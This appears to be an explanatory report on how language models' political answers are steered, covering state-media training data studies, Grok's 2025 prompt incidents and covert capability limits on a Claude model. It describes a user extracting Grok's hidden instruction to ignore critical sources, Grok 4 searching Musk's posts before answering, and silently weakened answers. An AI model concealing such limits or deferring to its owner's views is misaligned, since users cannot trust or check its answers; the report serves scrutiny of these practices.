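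Suppose a state article has 400 sequences, a web page has 900, and they share 120. The score is 120 divided by the square root of 400 × 900, which is 120 / 600, or 0.2. The team counted scores of 0.2 or higher as matches. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of them showed copying from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

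About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Pages about football and the weather matched at about the same rate. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison counts state text found on any website but Wikipedia text from only one web address, so it misses copies of Wikipedia articles elsewhere. When the team matched Wikipedia's text the same way as the state articles, the ratio fell to about 12, which is fairer and still large.

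Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from websites that the team could identify as government or news sites. The ten websites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. State wording had therefore often lost its visible source before any model was trained on it. Some of these pages may not have copied a particular article, because officials and companies across China use the same standard political phrases. A match shows that a page contains wording typical of the state, but whoever put it there may have acted without instructions.

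### Phrases that commercial models completed

To test whether commercial models had learned from similar text, the team selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and compared each model's continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if turning one ending into the other meant changing fewer than 40% of the characters.

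The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, and completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX no more often than that. A stricter limit of 20% roughly halved the rates for state phrases.

A model might complete an official slogan because the wording is easy to guess, without having seen it in a government article. The researchers checked this by counting how many different ways each opening continued in a sample of web pages. The state phrases had more varied endings than the ordinary ones, so predictability is a poor explanation for the result.

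They also tested random three-sentence passages from articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The models reproduced 37 different passages closely enough to count as matches. Four models continued a report of Xi's telegram of condolence to Vladimir Putin after an airliner caught fire in Moscow, which is strong evidence that they had trained on the report or a copy of it. It does not show that the report changed their answers to other questions, since a model can reproduce the telegram without describing Xi more favourably.

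### Training a model on scripted news

The third study tested that effect directly. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an openly available model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese text, and continued its training with one of three sets of documents:

- **Scripted news:** newspaper articles that followed government scripts.
- **Other state-controlled news:** articles without a known script, matched to the first set by broad topic, year and length.
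- **General web text:** Chinese documents from CulturaX, without those that resembled the state-coordinated articles.

They then used the same English examples to train every version to answer questions. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of a Llama model that had not received the extra Chinese text. If the documents had made no difference, each new version would have given the more favourable answer about China half the time.

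After training on 6,400 scripted articles, Llama gave the more favourable answer to questions in Chinese almost 80% of the time. Training on the other two sets also made its answers more favourable, but by less. Some of the change therefore came from training on more Chinese text of any kind, and the scripted articles added to it.

The researchers asked the models in Chinese whether China was an autocracy. The original model answered yes, as did the version trained on 64,000 general web documents. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that "China is a democratic country". The version trained on other state news also answered no, but called China's political system a hybrid.

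The scripted articles also changed answers in other languages, most strongly in Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) with the simplified Chinese of the articles. The effect on English was weaker. Results were similar when the test was repeated with the newer Llama 3.1.

Llama's training included the state articles near the end, and the text used last tends to influence a model most. In a commercial model's training, such articles would normally be mixed with far more text from other sources. The experiment shows that scripted news can make a model's answers more favourable to China's government, but the 80% figure does not estimate the effect on ChatGPT or Claude.

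### The same question in Chinese and English

If Chinese-language state media had influenced commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The team asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages and translated the answers. Nine research assistants then compared the paired answers without knowing which language each had been written in. On average, they judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, no different from guessing.

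The team then repeated the test with four models and a language model as the judge.

| Model | Chinese answer judged more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Waight and colleagues have since repeated the audit with current models on their companion website. These models tend to be even more positive about China when the question is in Chinese.

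The fifth study used 952 questions about Chinese politics that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and the language difference persisted. The researchers' figures imply that only about 1.7% of Chinese-language conversations in their ChatGPT collection began with a request about Chinese politics. Half of those requests were for essays and other new text, which could carry the slant to readers who never used the chatbot.

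For the last study, the researchers chose 37 other countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. They asked the models about each country's government, institutions and leaders in that language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models tended to favour its government in the local language. In the countries with the freest press, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones, or less so.

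### Which links are causal

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| State text is in open training data | Matching word sequences | Direct observation |
| Commercial models have learned from it | Completed phrases and passages | Strong indirect evidence |
| Learning from it changes answers | Extra training for Llama | A causal effect on the models tested |
| Commercial models answer differently in Chinese | The same questions in two languages | A causal effect of language, for reasons the test does not identify |
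| Less press freedom goes with more favourable answers | Comparison of 37 countries | A correlation |

Several things besides state media could make a model's Chinese answers more favourable to China's government. People who write in Chinese may think better of that government than people who write in English, even when nobody has told them what to write. Censorship removes criticism from the web, so the state could also influence a model by deleting text, leaving a one-sided picture for the model to learn from.

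A commercial model may also keep more of a slant in its Chinese answers if its later training was mostly in English. When the researchers translated the Llama model's question-answering examples into Chinese, the effect of the scripted news shrank.

The comparison of countries has similar weaknesses, because countries with little press freedom also differ from others in wealth and in how much people publish online. However, the pattern largely disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States in the same languages, so the models were not just more complimentary about every country in those languages.

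Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state media control best explains the results of all six together. It is reasonable to conclude that such control contributes to the difference between Chinese and English answers. How much it contributes is unknown, because nobody has compared a commercial model with an otherwise identical one that never saw state media.

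### Text written for other readers

China's central government ordered newspapers to print its scripts, so it did not need to buy space in them, and a test for payment would not detect its influence. This also differs from the usual information subsidy, such as a press release, which a British editor could throw away.

The theory fits the next stage better. State media are often free to read, while many independent publishers charge readers or, like the New York Times, sue to stop AI companies from using their articles without payment. A developer can therefore gather the state's account for less than the independent one, even though the state never offered it. The developer saves money, and the user receives an answer that may lean towards the cheaper material.

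Israel's contract with Clock Tower X mentions chatbots, but the Chinese scripts were written for newspaper readers, and most of them predate ChatGPT. The researchers believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. Hendrix (2026) also reports this view in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, although "launder" might suggest a deliberate attempt to hide the source. The training process removes the source regardless of what the government wanted.

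An answer can serve a government's interest even if nobody planned it, so it can count as a steered answer. Governments that read this research may start trying to influence answers deliberately. The same mechanism can also spread useful information, since a small additional study of vaccination schedules suggested that health authorities influence models' answers too.

### State media from 136 countries

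Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, released a dataset of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. They extracted the articles from two open training sets, FineWeb and FineWeb-2. Some articles appear in more than one web crawl, and removing the repeats would leave 58 million.

Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, as well as outlets whose content a government controls. Among English-language state media pages, the controlled outlets' share rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The share rose after 2016 because there were more pages from controlled outlets. The later rise was mainly due to fewer pages from independent outlets, many of which had begun to block web crawlers.

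The 93% is a share of state media pages only, and state media made up just 0.36% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying the figures gives a much smaller rise in controlled outlets' share of all English pages, from about 0.14% to 0.18%. The researchers also applied 2025 labels to every year. Those labels class the US government's foreign broadcasters as controlled, although these broadcasters counted as independent until 2024. With 2022 labels, the controlled share of state media rises from 33% to 82%.

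State media supply a larger share of pages in languages with little other text online. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and more than half of those state-media pages come from controlled outlets. They also supply 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, but the publisher there is an independent broadcaster. A high share of state media therefore does not necessarily indicate propaganda.

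For Chinese, the share is 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that matched state-coordinated media in CulturaX. The two projects used different training sets, lists of sources, and methods. Li and colleagues identified articles by web address, which finds everything on a listed outlet's website but misses a copy on the biotechnology company's website. Matching the text finds the copy, but only if someone has collected the original.

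Li and colleagues also tested retrieval, with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. They gave articles from the state media of countries that claimed each territory to four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose articles the models received, most strongly when the articles were in English. Supplying articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages but reduced their agreement with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the measure of accuracy.

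This effect is causal because the researchers chose which articles each model received. They could also list the articles used for any answer, remove them and ask again, whereas an answer that relies on training alone comes with no such list.

### What publishing training data would add

Matching works on a training set, as it did on television news, because the documents keep much of their original wording. An outsider with a collection of government scripts can find copies, count them and see which subjects they dominate.

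The method fails for a single answer. If a chatbot says that China's political system is democratic, thousands of state articles could have contributed to that answer, along with textbooks, forum posts and the developer's later training. Even a passage repeated word for word can be traced only to the script, not to a particular newspaper, because dozens of newspapers may have printed it on the same day.

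Princeton SPIA reports that the researchers want AI companies to be more open about their training data. If companies published the data, outsiders could search the documents a commercial model learned from, instead of an open substitute such as CulturaX. They could check whether the developer had filtered out state media and how much independent reporting remained in Uyghur or Belarusian. They could also warn people who use a language in which one government supplies much of the text.

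Publication would not identify scripts that nobody outside the government has collected, or reveal who wrote an unsigned article. It would also not show how much a group of documents changed the model's answers. Measuring that would still require training a second model without them. Comparing small models would take less computing, but the results might not hold for large ones.

A developer that found too much state media in its training data could remove some of it before training the next model, since it is hard to remove the influence afterwards without damaging the model. Deleting every state outlet would also delete the BBC and more than a sixth of the Uyghur text. The developer could instead add independent sources, if it could find and afford them.

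It could also make answers agree across languages, for example by translating every question into English before the model answers. People asking in Chinese would then receive the same answer as those asking in English, but any state influence on the English answer would remain. Outsiders would also lose the differences between languages, which are the main sign of this influence visible without access to the training data.

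## Grok and a developer's unannounced instructions

A developer can steer its own assistant by writing an instruction, without needing outside text such as Chinese state news. The best-documented examples concern Grok, an assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI. Three times in 2025, users found signs that Grok was favouring somebody's political views. xAI confirmed that an instruction was responsible in the first two cases, but nobody found one in the third.

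### February: ignoring critical sources

Soon after xAI released Grok 3, a user of Musk's social network X asked Grok who spread the most disinformation there and told it to print all the instructions it was following. According to eWeek, the list included a rule the user had not written: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." VentureBeat credits the screenshots to a user known as Wyatt Walls, who also got Grok to criticise both men despite the rule.

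A chatbot can invent instructions when someone asks for them, so the screenshots alone were weak evidence. But Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that the line was real. In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reports that Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line once users pointed it out, and it was gone when Futurism checked for its article *Get Grokked*.

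Babuschkin said the system was "working as it should", because xAI let users see the prompt. That is partly fair, since an outsider found the line within days. But only people who asked for the instructions could have seen it. Anyone else who asked Grok about disinformation could have received an answer that accurately described the sources it used but left out the critical ones. Outsiders also have to rely on xAI's account of who wrote the line and why.

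### May: "white genocide" in unrelated answers

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that in the early hours of 14 May, Grok began telling X users about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. The phrase refers to a false claim that an organised campaign is killing white South Africans. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had promoted similar claims.

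Users could see that something was wrong without extracting Grok's prompt, because Grok posted these replies publicly on X and they had nothing to do with the questions. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, users might have taken the answers for Grok's ordinary view. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* compared the episode with the one in February and pointed out that Grok had often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues, so knowing that Musk owned Grok would not have been enough to predict these answers.

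xAI investigated and announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt for Grok's replies on X. IT-Online quotes its statement that the change told Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". The person responsible had got around xAI's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

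The company promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website that shows when each line was changed. Before then, users had to get the prompt from Grok itself.

### July: searching for Musk's opinion

The published prompts soon attracted criticism. On 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. xAI had chosen and published this instruction, so users could argue about it openly.

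The next episode had a different cause. xAI released Grok 4 the following day, and users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering controversial questions. In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes paying for an account to check this and asking the model, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." The summary of steps that Grok displays showed that it searched Musk's posts for words such as "Israel" and "Gaza" before answering "Israel".

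Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. He guessed that Grok had learned that Musk owned xAI and consulted Musk's opinions when asked for its own. The behaviour also varied. Another user saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison changed the question from whom "you" support to whom "one" should support, Grok compared both sides' arguments at length.

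On 15 July, xAI gave much the same explanation as Willison. It said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on "independent analysis" instead. In a comment in the prompt, a developer called the behaviour undesirable and wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder (2025). xAI had to add a line because the searches came from something the model had learned, rather than from an instruction in the prompt that it could have deleted.

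The summary of steps is good evidence that Grok consulted Musk's posts. Only a comparison with those posts removed from the search results could show whether they changed the answer.

### Hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a system card, a developer's report on its safety tests and precautions. One paragraph of the 319-page card said that Claude would give deliberately weakened help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that people who triggered the safeguards on hacking or biology saw a notice that a less powerful model had taken over, while those who triggered the AI development safeguard would see no notice.

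*Behold Mythos!* lists the methods in the original card. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, slightly adjust the model's training, or use steering vectors, which are numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its output in a chosen direction.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a tester who sent 1,000 typical requests would have had about a 74% chance of never encountering them. Even someone who received a weakened answer could have mistaken it for an ordinary failure.

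The surviving version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company feared speeding up other developers whose AI might lack comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service also forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models, and a section heading in the card calls the measures "competitive use safeguards". The safety reason may be sincere, but Anthropic would also have gained from giving its rivals worse help. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for the same kind of research.

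Anthropic apologised within days and made the limits visible. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, it explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner. Flagged requests now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice each time.

Unlike xAI in February 2025, Anthropic had announced the steering, but in a document few users would read. Two days later, Anthropic replaced the original description and recorded the change in the card's changelog. The promise that the safeguards would "not be visible to the user" can still be found in quotations, such as Mowshowitz's in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

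### What a published prompt leaves out

Publishing a prompt lets outsiders read a developer's standing instructions and see when they change. Willison noticed, for example, that Grok 4's prompt encouraged "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported. xAI had apparently removed a similar line from Grok 3's prompt after the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler".

A published instruction also makes it easier for an outsider to run a counterfactual comparison. xAI sells programmers access to its models and lets them write their own system prompts, so a tester could ask the same political questions with and without the line about media bias. The result would be only approximate, because the model programmers use may differ from the one that answers on X.

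Developers can also steer answers in ways that a published prompt would not show.

| Form of steering | Would the published prompt show it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A standing instruction | Yes, if the published copy is complete and current | Grok's instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased |
| A change to the prompt in use but not to the published copy | No | A repeat of the unauthorised change of May 2025 |
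| Behaviour learned in training | No | Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinion |
| The ranking of search results | No, if the search software does the ranking | A preference for certain news outlets |
| Changes triggered by particular requests | No, unless the developer publishes the triggers | The original limits on Claude Fable 5 |

Users can ask an assistant to print its prompt and compare the result with the published copy. Grok 4 readily printed its prompt, which allowed it to mention its instructions only when someone asked. But a model can omit lines or make them up, so a mismatch is only a reason to ask the developer for an explanation.

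Another approach is to ask the same questions for months and look for sudden changes. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a research primer on how chatbots handle politics, reports that such monitoring has revealed companies' unannounced moderation choices on political topics. This method can detect the effects of an unpublished instruction, but a model update could produce a similar change.

### Rules for how a model should behave

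OpenAI and Anthropic also publish longer documents about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which the company reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

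In the Spec, OpenAI is open about its own power over its models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, companies that build products on its models give instructions within them, and users direct the model within both sets of limits. But the Spec does not contain those companies' instructions, so if a mattress shop tells its OpenAI-based chatbot to favour one brand, customers will not find that instruction there.

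Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the constitution Anthropic uses in training Claude emphasises character more, while OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on rules. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be as candid about Anthropic's conduct and products as about anything else. This directly addresses the problem of a developer favouring itself, but it only shows readers what Anthropic wants.

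A model can fall short of a document like OpenAI's Model Spec because the training did not fully work, or because someone added a conflicting instruction. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Reuters. Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore certain sources in the same month that Musk was calling the model "maximally truth-seeking".

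Anthropic's system card includes tests of Claude's adherence to the constitution and of its political even-handedness. These tests provide more evidence of what Claude does than the constitution alone, but Anthropic chose them, and a good average score could be consistent with an exception that affects three requests in 10,000.

### What the US government asks vendors to reveal

On 23 July 2025, US President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directing federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

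A vendor can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, test results or other documents, so not every vendor has to disclose its system prompt. The order discourages agencies from demanding a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to request at least an acceptable-use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report bad answers.

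The February instruction might well have broken these rules if xAI had deliberately included it in a model it sold to an agency, because it protected a sitting president from criticism without the user's knowledge. But the vendor discloses this information to the agency, so people who use the same assistant at home may learn nothing from it. Documents from the time of purchase would not show a later unauthorised change. The order concerns ideology, so it would not require a vendor to reveal a commercial preference for one mattress brand.

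### The comparison with a newspaper

Newspaper owners appoint editors, endorse candidates and influence which stories their reporters pursue. A defender of xAI could argue that telling Grok to distrust the press is the same kind of editorial choice, and that users who dislike it can choose another assistant. *LLM Civic Discourse* shows that other developers also make choices about political answers. Anthropic aims for even-handedness, OpenAI mainly for objectivity, and Google's Gemini has been more reluctant to discuss politicians and elections.

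American law partly supports this argument. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta with claims of deceptive business practices because their chatbots had allegedly ranked Trump last when asked to compare five recent presidents' records on antisemitism. The legal scholar Genevieve Lakier said in Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* that Bailey could not use the threat of an investigation to change the chatbots' answers about the president.

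Bailey also demanded internal documents about how the companies select and suppress information. Evelyn Douek, another legal scholar, warned that officials can use such documents to embarrass companies into changing their policies, even when the officials would lose in court. This is a serious objection to letting politicians decide what developers must disclose. If developers published their prompts, officials would have less of an advantage over the public.

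The main objection to the newspaper comparison is that readers usually know a newspaper's editorial line and can see the same page as everyone else. If a conservative newspaper ignores a scandal, its rivals can point this out, and readers can allow for the omission. Only one user sees a private answer from Grok, and xAI can change the instructions between one question and the next. A user who has heard that Grok seeks the truth has little reason to expect its instructions to forbid certain sources.

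This contrast is weaker in some cases. Many readers don't know who owns their newspaper, and nothing on the page shows that an editor has dropped a story to please the owner. Some of Grok's answers are also public, including the May replies on X, where thousands of people could compare them and users noticed the problem within hours. The objection is strongest when an unpublished instruction affects private answers. xAI could address much of the objection by telling users about such an instruction, and it would still be free to make its own editorial choices.

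### Ownership instead of subsidy

The February case supports the view that a developer's own instruction may not be an information subsidy. The instruction lowered no one's costs, and there is no evidence that an outsider paid for it, so there was no known funding to disclose. Walls found the influence by asking for the instructions instead of looking for a funder.

Gandy's concept of an information subsidy is more useful if it remains limited to material that a source supplies to someone else. It could be widened to include owners, since Musk and other investors help pay for an assistant that many people use free, and users get their answers below cost, along with any preferences the owner has built in. But then everything Grok writes would be an information subsidy, including its help with arithmetic, and the term would no longer distinguish an instruction to protect Musk from an instruction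 to use short paragraphs.

Research on media ownership fits better, because it starts from the carrier's own interests. In *Local News and National Politics* (2019), Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain studied American television stations before and after the conglomerate Sinclair bought them. Compared with other stations in the same areas, the newly bought stations moved to the right and covered more national politics and less local politics.

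A tester could adapt this method to Grok by treating each change to its prompt like a change of owner. The tester would put the same questions to Grok and its rivals every week and check whether only Grok's answers changed after the prompt did. Because Musk's interests are public, the tester would know from the start to ask about Tesla, SpaceX, X and the politicians he supports. The weekly questions would have to begin before the prompt changed, because the tester couldn't collect the earlier answers afterward.
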